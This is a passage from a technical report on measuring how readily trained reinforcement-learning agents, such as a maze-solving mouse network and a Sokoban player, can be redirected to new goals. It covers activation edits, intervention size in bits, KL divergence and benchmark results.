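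One of their results shows why the untouched agent's score is a useful second floor, alongside random behaviour. On a grid where moves sometimes went astray, Sarsa and two model-based methods all failed to adapt, but Sarsa earned the most in the second phase. It kept going to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The best available reward was 2, so an agent could earn roughly half the maximum without changing its goal.

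Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known agents that learn world models from images, on a simulated arm with two joints and two targets. Neither agent adapted, and the problem was the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience on which both train their models. When the researchers left the old experience in the buffer, DreamerV2's model continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When they cleared the buffer at the start of the second phase, the model predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else, including at T2, so even good planning would not lead the agent there.

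*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by changing which entries a full buffer discards. Instead of the oldest entry overall, it discards the oldest entry near the agent's current position, so new experience around T1 replaces old experience around T1 and leaves the memory of T2 intact. To determine what counts as near, a separate network learns from early random exploration which states are a single action apart. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q all came close to the best possible reward in the second phase. DreamerV2's estimate for T1 fell to about 1, compared with about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer.

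The agents failed in 2022 mostly because they could not learn the new goal while remembering the rest of the world, which does not show that they could not have planned for it. LoCA tests an agent that is still learning, and the only intervention is a period of experience with lower rewards than the agent expected. An engineer who could write the new reward directly into a trained agent's model would avoid the problem with the buffer. That might be enough for PlaNet, which plans afresh at each decision. DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy in advance, so the policy would need further training before the agent's behaviour changed.

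Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that they changed only rewards, that exploration was easy in their environments, and that the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Longer tasks might also require better planning. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took another approach, giving the agent separate models for different parts of the environment and updating only the model for the part that had changed. This also let deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer adapt. They proposed two harder versions of the test, one with noisy rewards and one that also makes the ground around T1 slippery after the switch. The simplest form of their agent divides the environment by grouping states with similar rewards. This suits LoCA, where rewards mark out the regions that matter, but it might suit other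 environments less well.

LoCA also tests only one new goal, so even a perfect result reveals little about range.

### Does redirection have to cost competence?

A redirected agent may be unable to match a specialist even in principle. In the 2022 comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader argued that the algorithms that do best with a fixed amount of computation can almost never be retargetable. The reader's example was Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through possible moves, a method that would work for any goal on the board. But its search is fast because it relies on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that indicate which moves are likely to win, and on tables of solved endgames. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, the heuristics would point to the wrong moves and the tables would be useless.

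The pawn goal is a poor example if taken literally, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain another. The argument works equally well for the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible until move forty.

The same commenter expected the loss to be large, because good heuristics multiply the speed of a search. Sorting a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order takes exponentially longer as the list grows, while a good sorting method takes only a little longer than reading the list. If heuristics for winning help a chess engine anywhere near that much, a redirected engine without them would not be competitive.

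Rohin Shah made a related point about A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered so far and estimated distance left, which is called the heuristic. If an engineer changes the destination but the heuristic still estimates the distance to the old one, A* will explore in the wrong direction and may return a bad route. Shah argued that retargeting therefore means changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that it is unclear how anyone would do this for a powerful system.

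Wentworth replied that a system can generate its own heuristics by *relaxing* a problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints, and then using the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the full one. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so the straight-line distance gives A* a useful estimate of the remaining distance. If the exit moves, the same rule gives new estimates without any relearning.

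In *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth added that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar should begin by finding a free slot, whether they are planning a workout, a meeting or a trip to the cinema, because all three are constrained by the shortage of time. The rule would be less useful to someone with the same goals and plenty of time. Wentworth accepted that some heuristics are narrow. For example, straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate.

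Shah asked why training would produce such general heuristics in a system that only ever has one goal. Wentworth was thinking of a system that sets itself many subgoals and runs the same search for each. Shah agreed that the efficiency objection does not clearly apply to such a system, but still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the tasks they trained on.

Both sides may be right about their own examples. Two exits from a maze differ only in their coordinates, so the same distance rule works for both. But winning at chess and hoarding pawns depend on different features of a position. Relaxation could produce a heuristic for hoarding pawns, such as counting how many are under attack and ignoring the rest of the board, but it seems unlikely to be as good as one tuned for that goal.

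The LoCA results are similarly mixed. The table-based planner performed just as well after its goal changed, but with only 100 squares it could recompute everything and needed no heuristics. MuZero's search, like Stockfish's, relies on learned estimates of how good each position is, and training had fitted those estimates to the old reward. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains why MuZero adapted poorly, because it updates the estimates only for positions it visits.

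Settling the dispute would require measuring how much extra computation a redirected agent needs. Suppose a chess engine trained from the start to keep its pawns reaches a certain score while examining 10,000 positions per move. The experimenter redirects an engine trained to win to the same goal and raises its search budget until it gets the same score. If 20,000 positions are enough, the old heuristics were mostly reusable or the engine generated good new ones. If it takes ten million, the Stockfish argument is right for this goal. The budget should include any computation the engine spends making new heuristics, including by relaxation. Repeating the comparison on harder positions would show whether the penalty stays about the same or grows, as the sorting analogy suggests.

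Testing Wentworth's claim about environments requires a second comparison, in which the goal stays the same and the environment changes, for instance by giving the pieces different moves. If heuristics depend mainly on the environment, this should usually reduce performance more than changing the goal does. A commenter on Wentworth's essay proposed a further test to distinguish agents that can generate new heuristics when needed from agents that reuse a few old ones. The family of goals would have to include some for which the old heuristics work badly, since otherwise both kinds of agent would do well.

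### Checking that the goal changed

A high score on the new goal can come from a change in a single behaviour. If an edit makes the vase robot turn left whenever it leaves its charging station, and the windowsill happens to be on the left, the robot will reach the windowsill every time without having any tendency to seek it out.

To rule this out, the experimenter can start the robot in many places, including some from which it has to turn right, put a chair across its usual route, and see whether it still gets to the windowsill. The experimenter can also leave the shelf in the room and record where the failed runs end. If most of them end at the shelf, the old goal is still influencing the robot. If they end all over the room, the robot may have the new goal but lack the skill to reach it.

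In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model. The model read a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to mazes. The researchers compared each move with those of an optimal path-finder and found that the model's share of optimal moves fell as the grids got larger and more cluttered. A redirected agent's failures on hard layouts may therefore be due to the difficulty of the layouts, so a fair comparison has to test the specialist on the same ones.

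They then rotated and reflected the grids, and in another test swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The swap is an especially useful check because an agent that had only learned to favour one direction would walk away from the new goal.

A test with a decoy key revealed a weakness that these checks had missed. The model succeeded in every run when it needed the key to open a door blocking its way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short paths to the goal, the model picked it up 67% of the time. Its success rate in that setup was 71%, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

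## Intervention size and location: how much has to be changed

If an experimenter is allowed to train a new specialist for each goal, any agent will score well on range and retained competence, because each intervention contains a complete policy. These scores therefore mean little unless the experimenter also reports how large the interventions were. *The ground of optimization* requires only that the change be "microscopic". An experimenter could quantify the change by counting activations, weights, layers, bits, training steps or examples, by comparing it with normal variation, or by measuring how far the agent's behaviour moves.

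### When the intervention contains the policy

The robot on the three-by-three grid shows how small an intervention has to be. A *bit* is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one of N equally likely options takes log2 N bits. Naming one of nine destinations takes 3.2 bits, while dictating one of five moves in each of the nine squares takes 9 × log2 5, or 20.9 bits. An experimenter with 21 bits can therefore write out a complete policy, which could send even a robot that only looks up its next move in a table to any square. If 3.2 bits are enough to redirect the robot, the robot must supply the rest of the policy itself.

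A small intervention shows that the competence was already in the agent, but not that the agent plans. A robot that stored nine complete tables of moves and switched between them could also be retargeted with only 3.2 bits.

Testing in more situations makes it harder for an intervention to encode the whole policy itself. Specifying a move for every square of a 169-square maze takes about 392 bits, but those moves don't carry over to the next maze. Specifying the moves for a thousand mazes would take about 392,000 bits, while an agent that can already navigate might still need only the destination.

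Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a network implements a given algorithm by looking for a mapping between the two. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Finding a mapping without limiting its complexity is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

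Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a formal way to separate the two contributions. They define C(T), the complexity of a task at a required level of performance, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that level. C(T | θ) is the same length when the program can also use a trained model with weights θ. The information the model contributes is

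I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ).

If the shortest program that redirects a model to a new task is nearly as long as the shortest program that does the task without the model, the model contributes almost nothing.

Nobody can compute either length exactly, and C(T) is hard even to estimate because it requires finding the best program that uses no trained model. A practical substitute is to try the same interventions on an untrained network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this with Olmo3-7B, an open language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their best score was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from pretrained weights, so the interventions could not have produced the higher score by themselves.

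### Counting activations, weights and layers

The simplest measure is the number of values changed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partly redirected a network by changing one of the 32,768 activations in a layer. This count ignores the size of the change. They set the activation to +5.5, which could be ordinary or extreme depending on the values it normally takes. Measuring the change in standard deviations from the activation's usual value would show which. If the change is very large, a failure may mean that the edit disrupted the network, rather than that the network cannot be given the goal. But relative size does not measure effect either, because a large change to one activation may do little while a small change to another does a lot.

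Counts of changed weights can be just as misleading. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. After supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. By this count, reinforcement learning is a fairly small intervention.

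Measured by location, the intervention is large. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every weight matrix. The *rank* of the changes, meaning the number of independent directions in which a matrix moved, averaged over 99% of the maximum. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most changes fall in the middle layers, so the pattern may vary between models. It also finds that reinforcement learning changes more weights the longer training continues.

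The number of changed weights depends on rounding, so a count needs a stated precision. Language models often compute with a 16-bit number format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights looked unchanged in this format after a single step of reinforcement learning, even though about 99% had received a training signal. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until they become visible in the 16-bit format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates the effect but does not cause it, because reinforcement learning already tends to change some weights more than others.

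The Craftax transplants avoid this problem because the experimenter chose how many weights to move. The count is therefore the size of a change that was enough to produce the new behaviour.

An experimenter can also change many weights by setting far fewer values. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with over seven billion weights, from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers (26 bytes). Each number controls the strength of a fixed, random adjustment to several weight matrices at once, so together they change weights in many layers of the network.

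That result needed reinforcement learning. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training has to fit every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while a reward indicates only which attempts worked.

Qwen could already solve three-quarters of the problems, and Morris and colleagues note that it may have seen similar ones in its original training. Their experiment therefore shows how small a change can strengthen an existing skill. Giving an agent a goal it does not already pursue could take a much larger change.

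### Counting bits

Prompts, training examples and new weights can all be measured in bits, which makes their sizes comparable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs that adapt a language model in any of these ways, compressed the contents, and measured the length. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of text, raised the GSM8K score of Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Without adaptation, none of the models they tested scored above 30%. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and new weights at the longest. The curve of score against length is similar to a retargetability profile for a single goal, with the budget k measured in bits.

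Measured in bits, a change to a model can contain far less information than the number of changed weights suggests. Recording one bit for each weight of SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, takes about 3 billion bits, while the whole GSM8K training set takes about 30 million. A program that contains the data and trains the model on it can therefore be a hundred times shorter than one that lists a one-bit change for every weight.

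The bit count doesn't measure computation. A program that trains a model for a week can be as short as one that overwrites a memory register. The count also leaves out the search for the program, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the final program. And because a shorter program may always exist, their figures are upper bounds on the number of bits needed, just as a measured range is a lower bound on the true range.

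Earlier training can greatly reduce how much has to be changed. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After further training to make it an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. That training included GSM8K's own training data, which may explain part of the drop in program length. An agent may likewise need a smaller change to be redirected to goals it has practised than to others, so an experimenter should report the two groups separately.

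### One-off cost and cost per goal

Finding where an agent stores its goal may take months, but it only has to be done once. If the search takes effort F and each goal then takes effort c, redirecting the agent to n goals takes F + nc. Reporting only c leaves out the search, while reporting only the total for one goal makes an agent with a convenient goal slot look hard to retarget, even if every later goal takes almost no effort.

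In the maze network, for example, the edited layer has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 (2^15) activations. Specifying one activation therefore takes 15 bits, 7 for the channel and 8 for the position within it. Once the experimenter knows that a channel tracks the goal's location, specifying each new goal takes only the 8 bits for position.

A 13-by-13 maze has at most 169 squares. If all 169 are equally likely goals, any method needs at least about 7.4 bits on average to specify one. The edit selects one of the channel's 256 positions, which takes 8 bits, so it uses only about 0.6 bits more than the minimum.

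The table compares this with writing new values for all of the network's 3.5 million weights, at 16 bits each.

| What the experimenter specifies | First goal | Each further goal | All 169 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation in the layer | 15 bits | 15 bits | 2,535 bits |
| A position in one channel, named once | 15 bits | 8 bits | 1,359 bits |
| New values for every weight | 56 million bits | 56 million bits | about 9.5 billion bits |

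This calculation covers only the size of the instructions. It excludes the strength of the edit, which Mini and colleagues tuned by hand, and the work of inspecting the channels to find the useful ones. The edit also failed to direct the agent to some squares, so 8 bits are enough to specify a target but don't guarantee that the agent will go there.

The row for weights is also pessimistic. One could describe the retrained network by its training program and the new reward instead of listing 3.5 million values, and this might take far fewer bits. Recovering the weights would then require running the training, which took 200 million steps for the original network. Experimenters can show this tradeoff by reporting both bits and computation.

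### Training steps and examples

When the intervention is further training, the obvious measure of its size is the number of steps or examples. Both are easy to count, but they depend on the learning method as well as the agent. For example, the same agent may need ten times as many steps with a poorly chosen learning rate.

Examples can also differ greatly in how much information they contain. Morris and colleagues point out that if a model makes k attempts at a problem and learns only whether each was right or wrong, the rewards contain at most k bits. Their GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers it produced take up 208 bits. Morris and colleagues also cite work in which reinforcement learning succeeded with a single example, though a model can train on one example many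 times.

In a 2024 experiment, a researcher interested in Wentworth's proposal measured how many training steps it took to switch an agent's goal. The agent was a small network trained in a four-by-four grid containing three keys and a moving obstacle. One key was always blue and one always purple. In some periods the agent received a reward close to 1 for picking up the purple key and 0.1 for any other, and in other periods the blue key earned the higher reward. The agent lost 1 for hitting the obstacle.

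The reward switched every 15 *rollouts*, batches of experience collected between updates to the network. Each rollout combined 512 steps from each of 32 copies of the environment, so each period between switches lasted about 246,000 steps. After an initial learning phase, the agent's average return generally peaked between 0.9 and 0.95 by the end of each period, and results were similar across ten random seeds. An agent that picked up keys regardless of colour would average about 0.4 even if it never hit the obstacle, so the agent had clearly adjusted to the colour each time.

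At the start of training, the agent needed more than 15 rollouts to reach 0.9 on either colour. Later switches were faster, which suggests that the network kept something useful from one period to the next. The researcher guessed that the network had a separate representation of the goal, which training could change without changing the rest.

The experiment did not test that guess, because the researcher neither located a goal inside the network nor edited one. The network may have kept its ability to move around and avoid the obstacle, and relearned which colour to approach. Or it may have kept two sets of reflexes, one for each colour, and training may have strengthened whichever set earned reward. The agent had also practised both goals many times, so the results don't show how easily it could be retargeted to a new one. A better test would switch the reward to yellow keys and compare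 the number of steps the agent needs with the number an untrained network needs.

### Distance between the old and new policies

Instead of measuring the change inside the agent, an experimenter can measure the change in its behaviour. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which indicates how unexpected the new policy's actions would be to an observer who had learned to predict the old one. In a given situation it is

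D(new ‖ old) = the sum over all actions a of new(a) × log2(new(a) / old(a)),

where new(a) and old(a) are the probabilities that each policy takes action a. The experimenter then averages this over situations.

If a robot at a junction used to turn left half the time and now always turns left, the divergence is 1 bit. If it used to turn left 1% of the time, the divergence is 6.6 bits, and if it never did, the divergence is infinite. Swapping the two policies in the formula generally changes the result, so the experimenter has to state which comes first.

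The KL divergence between an agent's old and new behaviour is a poor measure of how hard the agent is to redirect. Overwriting two numbers in the vase robot's memory could make it turn left where it always turned right before, which would make the divergence infinite. Retraining millions of weights without changing the robot's behaviour gives a divergence of zero. Some of the divergence comes from the goal itself, since reaching the opposite corner of a room requires different movements however the robot works inside.

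KL divergence from the original policy is more useful as a warning of side effects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks and tested how much of their other skills they lost. Models with equal scores on the new task could be at very different distances from the original policy, and those further away had usually forgotten more. KL divergence measured on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes, the number of weights changed and the rank of the change were all less reliable predictors.

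*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. The correlation between KL divergence and the loss of other skills was 0.52, and in some comparisons a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting. Forgetting matters for retargetability because an owner may want to redirect an agent more than once. If redirecting the vase robot to the windowsill damages its ability to avoid chairs, the next goal will be harder to reach.

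Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, use KL divergence to define reachable goals. They group behaviours that are equally good for a given goal into a *telic state*. For a rat looking for food, all policies that are equally likely to find it belong to the same telic state. The *telic distance* is the smallest KL divergence between the agent's present behaviour and any behaviour in the target telic state, so it measures only the change the goal requires.

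A set of telic states is *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach all of them from its default policy in a finite number of updates, each with a KL divergence of at most a fixed limit δ. In this report's terms, the telic states correspond to the goal family, the default policy to the agent's native behaviour, and δ to the limit on the size of each update. Telic-controllability depends on both the agent and the set of goals, so the same agent can have it for one set but not another.

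Amir and colleagues give the example of a walker that starts at 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps. Its policy has two settings, the average step and the spread of the steps, which are initially 0 and 1. A policy succeeds if the walker is at least ten percentage points more likely to finish within one unit of 2 than within one unit of −2. They allow a change of one bit per step and report that this goal is reachable, but that it becomes unreachable when the target moves from 2 to 2.5. Their algorithm then adds an intermediate goal. Once the walker has adopted a policy for that goal, it can reach the shifted target.

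Those numbers don't follow from the formulas given. With an average step of 0.083 and a spread of 0.5, the walker would finish in the shifted target region about 28% of the time and in the region to avoid about 8% of the time. That policy is less than half a bit per step from the original, so a single update should be enough. The example still illustrates a stepping stone, but it doesn't show that one is needed here.

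The definition also allows any finite number of updates. The walker could reach almost any combination of average step and spread through enough small changes, so almost any set of goals it can physically achieve would pass the test. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024), an earlier paper on the same framework, allows only one update in its version of the example, which makes the test much stricter.

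At the other extreme, an agent that always takes the same action in a given situation would fail whenever a new goal required a different action, because the divergence would be infinite. The vase robot could fail for this reason, even though overwriting two numbers would redirect it. Telic-controllability therefore suits agents that change their behaviour gradually through learning better than agents whose goals an engineer can edit directly. For learning agents, reporting the share of goals reached within a fixed number of updates would turn the yes-or-no property into a measure of range.

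## Measurements inside two trained networks: a maze solver and a Sokoban player

Mini and colleagues made the first direct attempt to measure how far an experimenter can redirect a trained network by editing its activations. They studied a maze solver that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. The network receives a picture of a maze from above, with a mouse in the bottom-left corner and a piece of cheese somewhere else. Each turn, it moves the mouse one square up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the picture, so the activations halfway through the network still form a rough map of the maze. The network has no memory between moves.

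During training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which always lay in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues then tested the network with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes but ignored it and went towards the top-right corner in others.

To find out what made the difference, they collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, called the *decision square*. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to the corner, or close to the decision square, measured in steps or in a straight line. The network's native goal is therefore a mixture of two goals whose balance depends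 on the maze. This complicates any measurement of retargetability, because the mouse may reach squares near the corner without any edit.

### The channels that track the cheese

Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, looked through the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Mini and colleagues report that setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese, with no other obvious effect. They identified by eye 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position.

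A channel's activations might track the cheese's location but also encode other information, such as where the walls are, or they might not affect the rest of the network. To test for this, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those it had computed for a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

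Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese. The 40% is a stronger result than it appears, because two different cheese locations can lie down the same branch of the maze, and then the best move stays the same.

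Another version of the test gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves over every open square in 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% for swaps that ignored where the cheese was and 0.88% for swaps that kept its location the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made no clear difference. They note that this average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important junctions.

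### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

To redirect the mouse, the researchers picked a target square, found the corresponding position in channel 55, and held that one activation at +5.5 while the rest of the network ran normally. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. It sometimes ignored the target, just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores the cheese.

They scored the edit by its *normalised path probability*. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. Suppose this path has n steps, and the network gives the correct move a probability of p₁ at the first step, p₂ at the second, and so on. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

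P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If a target is three steps away and the mouse makes the correct moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the mouse will walk straight to the target with probability 0.216, the product of the three. The score is the cube root of that product, 0.6. Taking the root makes near and far targets comparable, because a mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.6 at every step scores 0.6 whether the target is three steps away or thirty.

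Mini and colleagues took 100 mazes, removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and coloured the square by its score. They call the result a *retargetability heatmap*. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 when they edited one activation in channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when they edited one activation in each of the 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.

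The paper shows the unedited network's scores in a heatmap and as part of a ratio but does not give their average, so it is unclear how much of the 0.647 is due to the edit. The unedited network already scores well on squares along the route from the start to the top-right corner, because the mouse tends to go that way. The ratio of edited to unedited scores was above 1 at every distance from this route, so the edits helped for both easy and hard targets.

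Scores fell as targets got further from the route to the corner, from roughly 0.9 on the route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it. A mouse that picked one of its five moves at random would score 0.2 for every square, so the edits did little better than chance on the most distant targets. Scores also fell as the mazes got larger, although when Mini and colleagues looked at three mazes in an earlier write-up, the mouse seemed easier to redirect in a large maze than in a smaller one.

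In many failures, the agent seemed to pursue its native goal. When the researchers swapped in activations from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese, so editing the 11 channels changes only some of the information about where the mouse should go.

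### Range, competence and cost in the maze

The goal family here is the set of open squares in a maze, all weighted equally. Range can be calculated from the heatmaps but not from the averages. An average of 0.647 could mean that every square scored about 0.65, or that 56% of squares scored 1 and the rest scored 0.2, the level of chance. If the required score is 0.9, the range is 0 in the first case and 0.56 in the second.

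The study has no specialist baseline for retained competence. If scores are rescaled so that random moves (0.2) get 0 and a perfect agent (1) gets 1, the one-channel edit scores (0.647 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.56, and the 11-channel edit scores about 0.62. A comparison with a real network would be fairer than one with a perfect agent. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, each with the cheese in a different-sized region at the top right. The largest region, 15 by 15 squares, would cover the whole of a 13-by-13 maze, so that network's score with real cheese on each square could serve as the specialist baseline.

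The edits changed either one activation or 11, so the study is good evidence that a tiny change can partly redirect the mouse. But it doesn't show how many squares the mouse can reliably reach.

Path probability is also an imperfect measure of whether the mouse reaches the target. A mouse that stands still half the time and otherwise always moves correctly scores only 0.5, although it always arrives. A mouse that takes a wrong turn and comes back gets no credit for recovering. An empty target square doesn't stop the mouse, so a mouse that walks straight over it on the way to the corner gets a full score. This wouldn't matter with real cheese, because the run ends when the mouse reaches it.

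The same score can also correspond to very different chances of success. If the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.9 at each step, it completes a five-step path without a mistake 59% of the time and a thirty-step path 4% of the time. An experimenter could avoid these problems by running the edited mouse many times and recording how often it reaches the target within a set number of moves, and whether it stays there.

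A reader of Mini and colleagues' earlier write-up asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just encode where the cheese is. Under this report's definition, editing the channel redirects the mouse either way, since the mouse ends up somewhere new. But the answer affects the range of behaviors that editing can produce. If the channel only represents the cheese's location, editing it is like showing the network cheese in a different place. This could send the mouse to different places, but no setting of the channel would make it explore every dead end or keep away from the walls.

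A further experiment suggests that some edits do work by changing what the network detects. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without the cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes the mouse behaved exactly as it did without cheese. Adding the vector had no clear effect. They also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version that had an open path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. If either vector controlled how strongly the network favours a destination, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects.

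### A follow-up with four targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends the maze study to a game called Heist. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network is related to the maze solver's but smaller.

The researchers placed the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze and removed the locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. Without edits, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. They then added the same number to every activation in one layer. In a late layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52% of the time. Edits to earlier layers worked better for the red key and the gem, which the agent took up to 75% and 50% of the time,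 respectively.

These figures give a rough retargetability profile if each of the four targets has a weight of 0.25, the experimenter may add one number throughout any one layer, and the success rate is used in place of retained competence. The range is 0.5 at a required success rate of 90%, because only the blue and green keys qualify. It is 0.75 at 70% and 1 at 50%. If the experimenter may edit only the late layer, the range at 50% drops to 0.75, because the gem's success rate never exceeded 3% there.

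The profile probably makes the agent look somewhat more retargetable than it is, because the researchers tried many numbers and these are the best results. They also say it is hard to predict which number will lead to which target. Still, the agent usually collected something, so the edits left most of its ability to navigate intact.

According to the study, the agent switches to the green key because the network's activations normally rise as the agent collects items. Adding a number to all of them makes them resemble the activations from later in the game, when the green key is the next target. If this is right, the edit moves the agent to a different point in a sequence it has already learned, and would be a poor way to introduce a target that was never part of that sequence.

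In another edit, the researchers set the activations covering three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. It still avoided the zeroed arms after the researchers shuffled the items, so the effect depended on the place rather than the item. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, whereas the experiments with added numbers pushed the network into unusual states.

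The maze solver has channels devoted to the cheese, but the Heist network mostly stores all four items in the same channels, at different levels of activation. An experimenter who looked only for a separate channel for each key could easily conclude that the network can't be redirected.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

None of these experiments shows whether the network plans a route or just picks a promising direction at each step. The best evidence of planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

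In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Like the maze solver, it keeps a map of the board in its activations, with 32 numbers per square in each layer.

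The researchers trained *linear probes*, classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of the network's activations. One probe predicted whether the player would step onto a given square later in the level, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off that square, and which way. Both did far better than probes that used the board as input, so the network had already computed much of what it would do later.

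Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for every square as arrows, which usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network also corrected some routes. For example, if two routes led to the same target, it would often redirect one of them to another target.

Extra time improved the network's plans. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box and target at the far end. The network solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but had to stand still for three steps first to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. One would expect this if each round of computation extends the plan by a limited distance.

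### Editing the route

Bush and colleagues then tested whether changing the plan would change the player's behavior. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network took the short route. To edit the plan, the researchers added the probes' weights for "never" on squares along the short route and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the network solved the level by the long route.

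For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random patterns of similar size. The table gives the average success rates.

| Edited layer | Player's path, probe pattern | Player's path, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

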